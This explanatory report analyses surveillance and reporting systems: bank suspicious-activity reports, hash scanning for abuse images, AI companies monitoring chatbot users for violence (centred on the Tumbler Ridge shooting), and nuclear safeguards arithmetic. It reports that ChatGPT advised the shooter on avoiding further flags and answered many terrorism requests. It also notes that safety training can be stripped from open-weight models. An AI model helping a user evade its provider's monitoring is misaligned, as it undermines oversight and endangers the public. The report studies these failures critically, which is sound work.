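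Nobody outside the Chinese government can check how many attacks the old network prevented, or will be able to do so for the new one. The police may also measure success differently, since the system is meant to forecast protests as well as violence, and the authorities have used earlier versions to control the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang. ICWA cites Human Rights Watch's finding that Chinese authorities have treated people as suspicious for using the back door or not socialising with neighbours. Both habits are so common among harmless people that they are almost useless for predicting who will commit an attack.

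The upgrade is fairly cheap. The first generation of cameras cost about 300 billion yuan, while the new contracts the Financial Times examined run from one to ten million yuan per district. This suggests that local governments are mostly adding AI to existing cameras, so the software will analyze footage of the same streets and still miss what an attacker prepares at home.

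## Banks and platforms that must report suspicion

Police run street cameras themselves, but governments rely on companies to monitor the payments and private messages those companies carry. Banks must report customers they suspect of laundering money, and American internet companies must report suspected child abuse images they become aware of. Together, they make millions of reports a year.

### From a payment to a report

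Suppose a man opens a bank account for a café. The bank checks his identity and asks how much revenue he expects. If he says US$20,000 a month but US$200,000 arrives from abroad, the bank's software raises an alert. An analyst reviews the payments and either closes the alert or files a suspicious activity report. The report goes to the country's financial intelligence unit, an office that collects such reports and passes them to investigators.

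American banks send their reports of suspicious activity to FinCEN, part of the Treasury. British banks send theirs to a unit within the National Crime Agency, which picks out the most sensitive reports for investigation and lets police forces search most of the others. American banks must also report cash transactions of more than US$10,000 in a day, even when they don't look suspicious.

ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) gives 4.7 million American suspicious activity reports for the 2024 fiscal year, or about 12,870 a day. OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* puts the next year's total at 4.8 million. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives only 4.1 million for calendar year 2025, and the difference in dates is unlikely to explain the whole gap. British firms filed 866,616 reports in the year to March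 2025, according to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026).

### How much use the reports are

American investigators often look up suspicious activity reports. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* reports that the main subject appeared in one in nearly 80 per cent of investigations by the tax authority's criminal branch. RegReport (2024) puts the figure for active FBI investigations at about 15 per cent, counting cash reports as well.

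Those figures are shares of investigations, so the share of *reports* that anyone uses could still be tiny. If an agency ran 10,000 investigations and each drew on ten different reports, it would use 100,000 reports, or about 2 per cent of a year's filings. Europol, the EU's police agency, found that investigators followed up only around 10 per cent of reports in the EU, a share that had hardly changed since 2006, according to Professional Security. The data are from 2014, and an ignored report may still help years later when somebody searches for the name in it.

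Authorities recover very little criminal money by any estimate. Europol estimated that European authorities capture less than 2 per cent of organised crime's yearly proceeds (*New Europol report shines light on multi-billion euro underground criminal economy*, 2023). Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimates the worldwide share at less than 0.1 per cent. According to the figures he used, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities recover about US$3 billion of an estimated US$3 trillion a year, while businesses spend more than US$300 billion on compliance.

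Nobody can count criminal income directly, and Pol calls the data "poorly validated" in his abstract. But even if the true total were a tenth of his figure, authorities would be recovering only 1 per cent of it. A more serious problem is that recovery figures don't include all the money the rules cause criminals to lose. If the rules force criminals to pay launderers an extra 10 per cent, they lose another US$300 billion a year (although the launderers, who are also criminals, gain it). Pol wants to judge the system by the crime it prevents and complains that governments never set a measure for that. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, also find efficacy hard to measure, but conclude that the system is expensive and "seems far from effective".

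Recovered money says even less about preventing a massacre, since an attack may cost no more than a second-hand car.

### Why banks report too much

A bank that fails to report a criminal risks a large fine, while one that reports an innocent customer usually loses only the time it took to write the report. OlarteMoure's summary of FinCEN's 2025 report mentions more than US$1.3 billion in civil penalties.

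Let *q* be the chance that a customer is a criminal, *F* the average penalty for failing to report one (allowing for the chance that nobody finds out), and *k* the cost of writing a report. Silence costs the bank *qF* on average, so it saves money by filing whenever

q > k ÷ F

If a report costs US$100 and the average penalty for failing to report a criminal is US$1 million, a bank saves money on average by reporting anyone with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a criminal. Sensible compliance staff may therefore file these reports while knowing that almost all of them are useless.

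When banks file more reports, the extra work falls on investigators, who can end up catching fewer criminals. Suppose banks file 20,000 reports, which include 900 money launderers, and investigators have time to read them all. After a round of heavy fines, the banks file 200,000 reports, which include 990 launderers. If investigators can still read only 20,000 and cannot tell which are best, they reach about 99 launderers, even though the banks reported 90 more than before. Good sorting software would recover some of the loss, but only if the reports contain enough information to sort by.

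Charging the bank US$1,000 for each report on an innocent customer would raise its threshold for reporting from a 1 in 10,000 chance that the customer is a criminal to about 1 in 900. But banks would also not report some real criminals, and somebody would have to decide which customers were innocent. Regulators could get much of the same benefit by no longer requiring reports that nobody needs.

American banks routinely file suspicious activity reports on cannabis businesses because federal law prohibits these businesses, even though many states allow them. The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025) finds that in roughly 80 per cent of these reports, the bank only acknowledges that its customer sells cannabis and flags nothing suspicious.

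Britain has tried requiring fewer reports. A firm that suspects it is handling criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for a defence against prosecution before it goes ahead with a transaction. In 2023 the government raised the threshold for these requests to £1,000, so firms need not ask about smaller sums. The agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* records fewer requests afterwards and no marked effect on the value of assets denied to suspects. This is encouraging, but the total value was almost bound to hold up, because even 10,000 requests about sums under £1,000 involve less than £10 million. Small payments may still be the ones that matter in terrorism cases.

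### What machine learning can change

Suppose a bank's old rules raise 10,000 alerts a month and lead to 500 reports, and a machine-learning model raises 4,000 alerts that lead to the same 500 reports. Precision, measured as the share of alerts that become reports, rises from 5 to 12.5 per cent, and the bank saves a lot of analysts' time. But the financial intelligence unit still receives the same 500 reports, and the higher precision doesn't show whether they were the right ones to file.

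A bank can't easily find out whether its reports were right, because the National Crime Agency does not routinely tell firms what became of them. A model trained on the bank's own records therefore learns mostly to imitate its analysts, and will probably overlook any way of laundering money that they have always overlooked. A fall in the number of alerts would not show whether the model detects laundering better than the old system. A proper trial would include having analysts examine a random sample of customers whom neither system had flagged, or running planted test accounts through the bank, as researchers did with test orders to DNA suppliers.

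AI could also make over-reporting worse. If a language model drafts reports and cuts the cost of each from US$100 to US$10, the threshold in the formula falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. The bank would then have good reason to report many more customers.

Each bank also sees only its own accounts, so a launderer who spreads his money over five banks may look ordinary at all of them. American law lets banks share information about such customers, and more than 6,100 institutions have registered to do so. But in the 2024 fiscal year FinCEN counted only 48,223 reports that mentioned this sharing, about 1 per cent of the total, and just 62 of those concerned terrorism. More sharing might improve detection more than a better model at any single bank would.

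### Matching known images

Internet companies have an easier target when they look for copies of images already identified as child abuse. A company's software computes a hash, a short code derived from a file, for each picture users upload. The company compares it with a shared list of hashes of known abuse images and reports any match. The main clearing house is the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, whose analysts check an image at least three times before adding its hash to the list.

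An exact hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so companies also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when a picture is resized or compressed. Perceptual hashes catch more copies, but they can also match an innocent picture.

Officials and researchers disagree about how often that happens. According to Root.cz's *Chat Control*, the European Commission has repeatedly claimed an error rate of one in 50 billion images, while Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at KU Leuven in Belgium, found error rates of up to 10 per cent, especially for pictures that show only a face. TechRadar's *Chat Control* reports that more than 600 scientists have signed a letter calling these hashes less precise and easier to evade than their makers claim. The technology chief of the Internet Watch Foundation, a British child-protection body, has dismissed such criticisms as misconceptions.

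Neither number is a believable average for ordinary use. By the 3/n rule, confirming the Commission's figure would require testing about 150 billion harmless images without a false match. If 10 per cent of all pictures matched by mistake, a service that handled a billion a day would produce 100 million false matches daily. Companies worldwide reported only 29.4 million images in all of 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. The real rate is probably very low for most pictures and much higher for a few types, such as portraits.

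Hash matching works as well as it does because the software has a copy of what it is looking for, as the London cameras have photographs of wanted people, but it misses anything new. More than half of the images that companies reported in 2025 were duplicates, and pictures of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. A match can lead police to somebody who is abusing children now, even though the picture itself may be decades old.

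### New images and grooming

To find new abuse images, a company needs a classifier, which is software trained on examples to estimate what a picture shows. To detect grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online for sex, the company has to judge a conversation, where the same sentence may be innocent from a classmate but alarming from a 40-year-old stranger.

The scientists' letter says that nobody can currently build a reliable system for either task with error rates below a few per cent. Even a 1 per cent error rate would be far too high for scanning everybody's pictures, because abuse images are rare and the classifier would wrongly flag about 10,000 of every million pictures. A company can either run the classifier only on accounts that already look suspicious or pay people to check all the flagged pictures, including many private ones that users took of their own children.

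Legal duties have raised the volume here too. A 2024 American law, the REPORT Act, requires companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking, as they already do abuse images. In 2025 reports of enticement rose 158 per cent to 1.4 million, and reports of trafficking rose 323 per cent. NCMEC regards the trafficking figures as a more realistic picture of the problem. That may be right, but the numbers would also rise if companies were reporting anything doubtful. In more than 800 of the enticement reports, or about one in 1,750, an offender travelled to meet a child. Those cases alone may justify the effort if somebody finds them in time.

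Amazon's AI division made more than 1.1 million reports in 2025 after it detected possible abuse images in AI training data. None contained information that police could use to find an offender or a victim. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved in early 2026, so feedback from the receiver can help.

American law requires platforms to report child sexual abuse material they become aware of, but using NCMEC's list of known material to look for it is voluntary. A platform that doesn't look will have little to report, whereas banks have to look for suspicious activity and therefore report too much. More than 2,000 companies have registered with NCMEC, but just over 300 sent any reports in 2025, and five of them sent more than three-quarters of the total.

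DNA suppliers face both tasks. Comparing an order with the sequence of a known pathogen is similar to matching a known image, while recognising a redesigned protein is closer to judging a new one. A duty to screen therefore works best when the law can specify what to screen for. A duty to "report anyone who may be planning an attack" gives companies no list to check, and if they faced heavy fines for not reporting, they would probably file many reports about innocent people, such as chemistry teachers.

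### What reaches the police in Germany

NCMEC sends reports about German users to the BKA, Germany's federal criminal police. In 2024 the BKA received 205,728 of them, nearly four times as many as in 2020. The BKA judged 106,353 of them, or 52 per cent, to be criminally relevant under German law (BKA, 2025).

Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, describes the other half as false reports. Some surely are, but the figure does not measure the software's error rate. A picture can match NCMEC's list correctly and still be legal in Germany, and the total mixes known images with new ones and conversations. This may be little comfort to an innocent family whose holiday photographs end up with the police.

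An agency can receive too many reports to handle even when about half of them are relevant. The BKA's reports have a precision of 52 per cent, about 500 times that of the imagined search for plotters. Yet according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, its officers are already overwhelmed, and they passed cases on to state authorities about 16,000 times in 2024. Several reports may belong to one case, so the BKA did not necessarily drop the other 90,000 relevant reports. But officers still have to look at all 205,728 to find the relevant ones.

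According to the BKA's *Keine Entwarnung*, minors make up about half of the suspects in cases involving sexual images of children or teenagers. They often film themselves or forward pictures without thinking, whereas someone planning a serious crime would probably be more careful.

### The effect of encryption

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so the company carrying it cannot compute a useful hash of its contents. If half the people who trade abuse images move to encrypted services, scanning on the other services will find about half as many of them, however good the software is. The people who move are also likely to be more careful than those who stay.

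Total report numbers don't reliably show how far this has happened. Reports to NCMEC fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, as Fight the New Drug notes, but NCMEC had begun to bundle reports about the same viral material, and platforms had changed their behaviour in other ways. A fair measurement would compare how many separate offenders one service reported before and after it introduced encryption.

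People who receive a message can still report it. The public sent NCMEC about 170,000 reports in 2025, including more than 5,700 from victims. Public reports made up less than 1 per cent of all reports, and they help little when both people in a conversation want to keep it secret.

Client-side scanning would get around encryption by checking pictures on the phone, before it encrypts them or after it decrypts them. The scientists compare this to putting a camera in every living room to detect domestic disputes. Supporters can reply that a hash list matches only particular files, whereas a camera records everything. But a phone that can check pictures against one list can check them against another, and the owner has no easy way to know what is on the list.

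### European law in late 2026

EU privacy law forbids companies from monitoring private messages without users' consent. From 2021, a temporary exemption let them voluntarily scan messages for child abuse. In March 2026 the European Parliament refused by a single vote to extend the exemption, as Mondaq's *Chat Control* recounts. It lapsed on 3 April.

The BKA had warned of a drastic fall in reports. By June it was still receiving more than 500 a day, slightly fewer than before, and it could not link the decline to the change in the law. Meister concludes that the exemption was unnecessary. But Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced they would keep scanning on other legal grounds, so the lapse does not show what happens when scanning stops. It suggests that, for a few months at least, the largest companies' policies mattered more than the exemption.

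The Council, which represents the member states, adopted a new exemption on 23 July. According to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, the exemption expires on 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, as Parliament had demanded.

Negotiators are still working on permanent rules. The Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan even encrypted messages. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that, as of late November, negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users, and to require advance approval. The next round of talks was due on 8 December.

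Parliament's version would spare almost everybody from scanning and avoid the least reliable software, but police would need a suspect before a search could begin. EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* includes the claim that up to 80 per cent of investigations into child sexual abuse start with a report from an internet company. If that is roughly right, the police had never heard of many of the offenders whom scanning now finds, so no judge could have approved a search for them.

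## AI companies watching their own users

AI companies can also come across people the police have never heard of. The company that runs a chatbot receives every message its users send, because its model has to process a message to answer it. Encryption may hide the conversation from outsiders, but not from the company.

People also tell chatbots things that would never appear in a bank transfer or an order for laboratory supplies. Someone planning an attack may ask for advice about it or describe it in detail, sometimes months beforehand, so the company has a good chance of seeing the preparations early. But novelists, history students and worried parents also ask about violence, and the company has to tell them apart from people planning attacks.

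### From a message to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company tries to detect and respond to dangerous uses of ChatGPT. Software analyses what users write and how they use their accounts, using classifiers, blocklists, hash matching and language models that can reason about a conversation. Trained staff then review flagged material, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. After a ban, OpenAI may close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

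Only a few cases reach the deeper investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk against structured criteria and consult mental health and behavioural experts about the difficult ones. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. It had promised less in 2025, saying that "a small team" reviewed such conversations and that it "may" refer imminent threats, as Al-Sibai reported for the technology site Futurism.

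A small team can read very little of what a large chatbot's users write. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot each week and the company's software flags one in 10,000 of them, or 50,000 people. If each case takes ten minutes to read, the company needs about 210 full-time reviewers, not counting anyone who investigates cases in depth. Flagging half as many people would halve the number of reviewers needed, but the company would probably miss more of the dangerous users.

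OpenAI's account gives no error rates for any of these steps. OpenAI does have a new classifier that looks for child abuse images, including previously unseen ones. In early tests with partners, it flagged 48 per cent fewer images and still detected the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. An image it flags is therefore about twice as likely to be abusive (1 ÷ 0.52 = 1.9).

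That should save reviewers a lot of distressing work. But the result would be the same whether precision rose from 1 to 2 per cent or from 40 to 77 per cent, and it doesn't show how many abusive images the classifier missed. A classifier for planned violence would be harder to test, because a reviewer can usually recognise an abusive image by looking at it but may not learn for months whether a threat was real.

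### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia, Canada. CityNews' *Family of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim files civil claim against OpenAI* (2026) gives the reason as misuse in "furtherance of violent activities". Staff reviewed the account and OpenAI closed it. Some employees urged the company to alert the authorities, according to reporting summarised in Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026).

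OpenAI decided not to. Its threshold at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. In a letter to the Canadian government, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, writes that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" in what it could see.

The teenager quickly moved to a second account. Mother Jones, which reviewed parts of her chat history, reports that up to February 2026 she repeatedly asked ChatGPT about building and using firearms. She also discussed explosives and suicide with it and had it write fantasies about mass shootings. ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid further flags.

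On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, then five children and a staff member at the local secondary school, and finally herself. WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that another 25 people were injured. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. The public learned about the first account from *The Wall Street Journal* eleven days after the attack.

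### Where the chain broke

On the first account, the early steps worked. About eight months before the attack, the software picked out one teenager from hundreds of millions of users, and a reviewer agreed that something was wrong. But the company did not refer the case to the police, so they could not decide whether they had grounds to act.

The ban may have made things worse, because it alerted the teenager to the monitoring and gave her a reason to open a new account without the history that had alarmed the reviewers. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it failed to connect the two accounts. Similarly, in the Southport case, police could not find an earlier referral because someone had misspelled the boy's name. People banned for violent conversations are a small group with a much higher base rate of violence than the general public, so recognising them when they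 return would probably help more than slightly improving the classifier used on everyone.

It is less clear what went wrong with the second account. The software may never have flagged it, or a reviewer may have dismissed the flag. O'Leary doesn't say which in the letter. The remedy depends on which happened, because a better classifier won't help if reviewers dismiss its flags.

We also don't know whether a referral in June 2025 would have saved anyone. Mother Jones notes that the teenager had a history of behavioural problems and psychiatric hospitalisations, so a call from OpenAI might have led local police or doctors to reassess someone they already had reason to worry about. The Southport case shows how easily a referral can achieve nothing, but somebody would at least have had to decide whether to look into her.

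In October 2026, the FBI arrested a Washington State resident for allegedly conspiring with the shooter and sending her money and advice during the last six months of her life. Prosecutors say the two messaged daily on Discord, a social platform. The defendant has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, Discord held a second set of evidence about the same plot, and an investigator who could see both Discord's and OpenAI's evidence would have had a much stronger case than either company had alone.

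### Looser rules

After the attack, OpenAI promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on how sensitive its software is. O'Leary also describes looser referral criteria, which no longer require a user to mention a target, a method and a date. She writes that OpenAI would refer the first account if it discovered it today.

She said the company had adopted the looser criteria "several months" earlier, while the shooter was probably still using her second account. If OpenAI had applied the new criteria to accounts it had already banned, it should have referred the shooter's first account before the attack. The letter mentions no such review. Rechecking old cases whenever the rules change would take little work compared with reading new conversations, and a language model could do much of the sorting.

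OpenAI still requires a risk to be imminent before it reports a user, yet it says it would now report an account it closed eight months before the attack. Reviewers may have misjudged signs of urgency in the messages, or OpenAI may now use "imminent" to mean something much weaker. An outsider would have to read the messages to tell, but British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

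### The lawsuits

The family of a 12-year-old girl who was critically injured sued OpenAI in March 2026. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The following week, the families of the six people killed at the school filed suits in a US federal court, claiming wrongful death, negligence and product liability. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that witnesses filed 30 more suits in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed these on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation.

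The plaintiffs in the September suits claim more specifically that staff recommended telling the police and that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that OpenAI denies this. British Columbia, which filed its own suit in California later that month, also claims that reviewers advised notifying the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

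These accusations are unproven, but the right remedy depends on whether they are true. If reviewers thought the case fell below the threshold, a looser threshold would address the failure. If they thought it was serious enough and executives overruled them, executives could do the same under any threshold. A better remedy would then be to let reviewers contact the police themselves or to have an outsider check the cases the company decides not to refer.

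Large damages could also push OpenAI to over-report, as banks do, because a needless referral mostly burdens the user and the police.

### How strong a warning should be

The argument for requiring an imminent risk is that a wrong referral can do serious harm. Police who believe somebody is about to start shooting may arrive with guns drawn, as they did outside the school near Baltimore. The argument against it is that preparation for an attack can take months, and a company that waits until the danger is imminent may leave the police only hours to find the person.

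A rough calculation shows how much depends on the threshold. Suppose a company bans 50,000 users a year for violent conversations, and ten of them will later commit a mass shooting. A banned user then has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being a future killer. If the company referred all 50,000 to the police, who visited each one at US$500 per visit, the visits would cost US$25 million. If they stopped one in ten future killers, they would prevent one attack a year. With eight deaths per attack and each life valued at US$10 million, that would be worth US$80 million.

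By this measure, the visits are worth the money. But the police would visit 49,990 people who were never going to shoot anyone. Some users would stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts that frighten them, which is a loss if talking helps. Al-Sibai writes that people were "incensed" in 2025 to learn that OpenAI might report them.

If the company instead refers 800 of the 50,000 and picks them no better than at random, it will refer one of the ten killers only about once every six years. A strict threshold therefore works only if reviewers are good at telling killers from other banned users. Evidence of how well reviewers do this would be more useful than almost anything else OpenAI could publish.

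A company could use two thresholds. It would call the emergency services when an attack seems imminent. When the signs are serious but no attack seems imminent, it would ask for a welfare check, in which an officer or a mental health worker visits to see whether the person needs help. The Tumbler Ridge case might have met the second threshold in June 2025 even if it did not meet the first.

### More than 200 referrals

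OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, a rate of about 800 a year. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The letter to Canada mentions hundreds of millions of users. If there were 500 million, 200 referrals would be one for every 2.5 million users.

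Without data on outcomes, nobody outside the company can estimate the precision of these referrals. OpenAI says they "are making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to two news reports. One is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers.

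OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The Brazilian police held him for 54 days. On 13 August he was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is reasonable, because a message can look like a plan when it is an answer to the chatbot's question.

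The case is encouraging because the police acted on the information even though it had to pass through a company and two governments. But the arrest does not prove that the police prevented a murder, because the farmer might never have acted. A court would have to decide whether he had even made a serious plan. Counting back 54 days from 13 August puts the arrest around 20 June, so OpenAI must have reported him before July, and he can't be one of the 200.

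OpenAI reports suspected child abuse far more often than it reports planned violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, or more than 300 for each referral about violence. Much of the gap probably reflects differences in how common the two problems are and how easy they are to recognise. OpenAI also has a legal duty to report abuse material, but it uses its own criteria to decide when to report violence.

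The same page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in those six months. If OpenAI was already making 200 referrals a quarter, it made about 14 referrals to the police for each emergency request it received. The two figures cover different periods and may not count the same kinds of case. Still, the gap makes sense, because the police can hardly request data on a user they don't know about.

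### Evidence to the Southport Inquiry

Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, gave evidence to the second phase of the Southport Inquiry in November 2026. Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*, a summary on a news aggregation site, reports that he defended the decision on Tumbler Ridge by repeating that the company had not seen credible and imminent planning. He said experts on the legal team make such judgment calls and that the process has improved since.

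The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism gave the Inquiry a list of more than 30 publicly known cases in which people had used AI to prepare or carry out violence. The group links these cases to more than 70 deaths, as Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* also reports. The cases involved eleven AI models. Fishman was not surprised that so many involved ChatGPT, since it is by far the most widely used chatbot.

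The list could be very useful for measuring surveillance, though it doesn't show that those people would be alive without AI, because an attacker who asks a chatbot a question might have found the answer elsewhere. For each case, investigators could ask whether the provider had flagged the user before the attack and, if so, what it did. Adding the real plots that referrals stopped would give a rough estimate of sensitivity. If a company had missed ten attackers in a year and its referrals had stopped five others, it would have caught a third of the fifteen. Nobody has published such a count, and deciding which plots were real would be difficult.

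Tech Against Terrorism also found that ChatGPT refused only 48 per cent of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80 per cent for other models. These rates are weak evidence about monitoring, because a company can flag a request whether or not its chatbot answers it. A reply can also be harmless, since OpenAI says that it lets ChatGPT discuss violence for educational or preventive reasons while leaving out operational instructions. The comparison would be more informative if it included how many answers would have helped an attacker.

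### Milder responses

OpenAI has announced several measures that don't involve the police. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user keeps fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after this happens several times. ChatGPT will also give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it closes their teenager's account over violence.

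Ending an innocent user's conversation by mistake annoys them for only a few minutes, and mistakenly alerting a parent is more embarrassing but still tolerable. However, as with the ban in Tumbler Ridge, the user learns that the company has noticed, and a determined person may respond by opening another account or using another chatbot. These measures probably work best on people who are still undecided.

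The company plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027 covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months after that. As Rijo observes, it has not committed to publishing any particular figures. The most useful would be the number of users it banned for violence, the share of them it referred to the police, and what the police found when they followed up. With a few years of those figures, researchers could begin to estimate precision.

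### Groups and organised misuse

Organised groups and lone attackers leave different traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes networks that used ChatGPT for "pig butchering", a fraud in which the criminal befriends the victim before asking for money. One network often approached American men in their forties who worked in medicine, by replying to their social media posts about golf.

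A friendly message about golf contains no sign of fraud that a classifier could detect. Someone has to notice that one user, or a cluster of accounts, is writing the same message to hundreds of strangers. A company that looks for such patterns across accounts can find groups that a message-by-message search would miss. But fraudsters repeat themselves because they need many victims. A small group planning one attack doesn't need to, and could spread its questions over several people and several companies' chatbots until no single provider saw anything unusual.

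### Models that nobody watches

All of this monitoring depends on users sending their messages to a company. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it work, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it privately. The developer doesn't receive those users' messages, so it can't flag a conversation or make a referral. Adam Hadley, the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, told the Southport Inquiry that users can also remove the safety training from such models and then question them about attacks as often as they like.

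Monitoring is still of some use even though people can switch to open-weight models. The Tumbler Ridge shooter kept using ChatGPT after OpenAI banned her, though she could have left. Many attackers are impulsive, and some will probably keep using the most convenient chatbot. But as private models become easier to use, the users whom companies can still monitor will increasingly be the careless ones. Referrals could then stay high even as companies monitor a smaller share of the most dangerous users.

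Somebody who switches to an open model run privately gives up some capability if the best closed models are ahead of the open ones. That matters little for a shooting, which needs no advanced science, but it could matter a lot for an engineered pathogen if only the most capable models can guide a novice through the difficult laboratory work. Even then, the protection lasts only until an open model catches up, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. A plotter who takes advice from an open model still has to obtain materials, so a DNA supplier may be the first company with a chance of noticing him.

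## Nuclear inspection and the monitoring of test explosions

A chatbot can give advice about nuclear weapons but can't supply the plutonium or highly enriched uranium needed to build one. Making either material usually takes a large industrial plant, and most governments have agreed to let outsiders check what such plants produce. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

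Inspections are limited in states that already have nuclear weapons. In India, Israel and Pakistan, inspectors check only the items listed in specific agreements. In China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, they check only facilities they select from a list the government offers. Safeguards therefore serve mainly to detect whether a state without nuclear weapons is starting to make them.

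### How much, how soon and how likely

The IAEA turns the general goal of preventing proliferation into a specific task by setting three numbers: an amount of material, a time limit and a probability of detection. Inspectors need numbers like these to decide how many containers to open.

The amount is called the significant quantity, and is roughly the material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The time limit is called the timeliness goal, and is how soon inspectors should detect that this amount has gone missing. The table gives the goals the IAEA published in 2001 for states where it had not ruled out undeclared material. The agency has since moved towards setting separate targets for each state, but its 2022 glossary keeps the same quantities and conversion times.

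| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal | Time to turn it into metal bomb parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months | 1–3 months |
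| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year | 3–12 months |

The goals roughly follow the conversion times, except for plutonium and highly enriched uranium in metal form. If a state takes the metal at a random time between monthly inspections, inspectors arrive two weeks later on average, when the state may already have made it into finished parts. However, the conversion times assume that the state has built and tested everything else it needs, and they leave out transport and final assembly.

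The third number is the detection probability. The IAEA commonly uses three levels when it plans how many items to check: 90 per cent (high), 50 per cent (medium) and 20 per cent (low). Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so that a state would have to empty four of them to get 8 kg. If N is the number of containers, D the number emptied and β the acceptable chance of missing the theft, the number to check is

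n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Inspectors have to check 88 of the 200 containers to have a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one. They have to check 32 for a 50 per cent chance and 11 for a 20 per cent chance. These numbers hold only if inspectors always recognise an empty container when they check it.

Whether a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough depends on what happens to a state that gets caught. In the simple inspection game described earlier, that chance deters a government only if its loss from getting caught would be more than four times what the bomb is worth to it. At 90 per cent, a loss of one-ninth of the bomb's value is enough. The IAEA calls the deterrent effect of safeguards "essentially non-quantifiable", because nobody can measure either the loss or the bomb's value to a government.

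### When measurement error is as large as a bomb

A plant that handles nuclear material as liquid, powder or gas can't simply count containers. The operator measures what comes in, what goes out and what remains, then calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero if measurements were perfect and nothing were missing. In practice it never is, so inspectors have to decide whether a shortfall is too large for measurement error to explain.

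A hypothetical plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, with an overall measurement error (one standard deviation) of 1 per cent, or 8 kg. To keep false alarms to 5 per cent, inspectors raise the alarm only when more than 13.2 kg (1.645 standard deviations) appears to be missing. If somebody takes 8 kg during the year, the chance of an alarm is only 26 per cent. At the 1 per cent false-alarm rate that the IAEA now gives as an example, the chance falls to 9 per cent.

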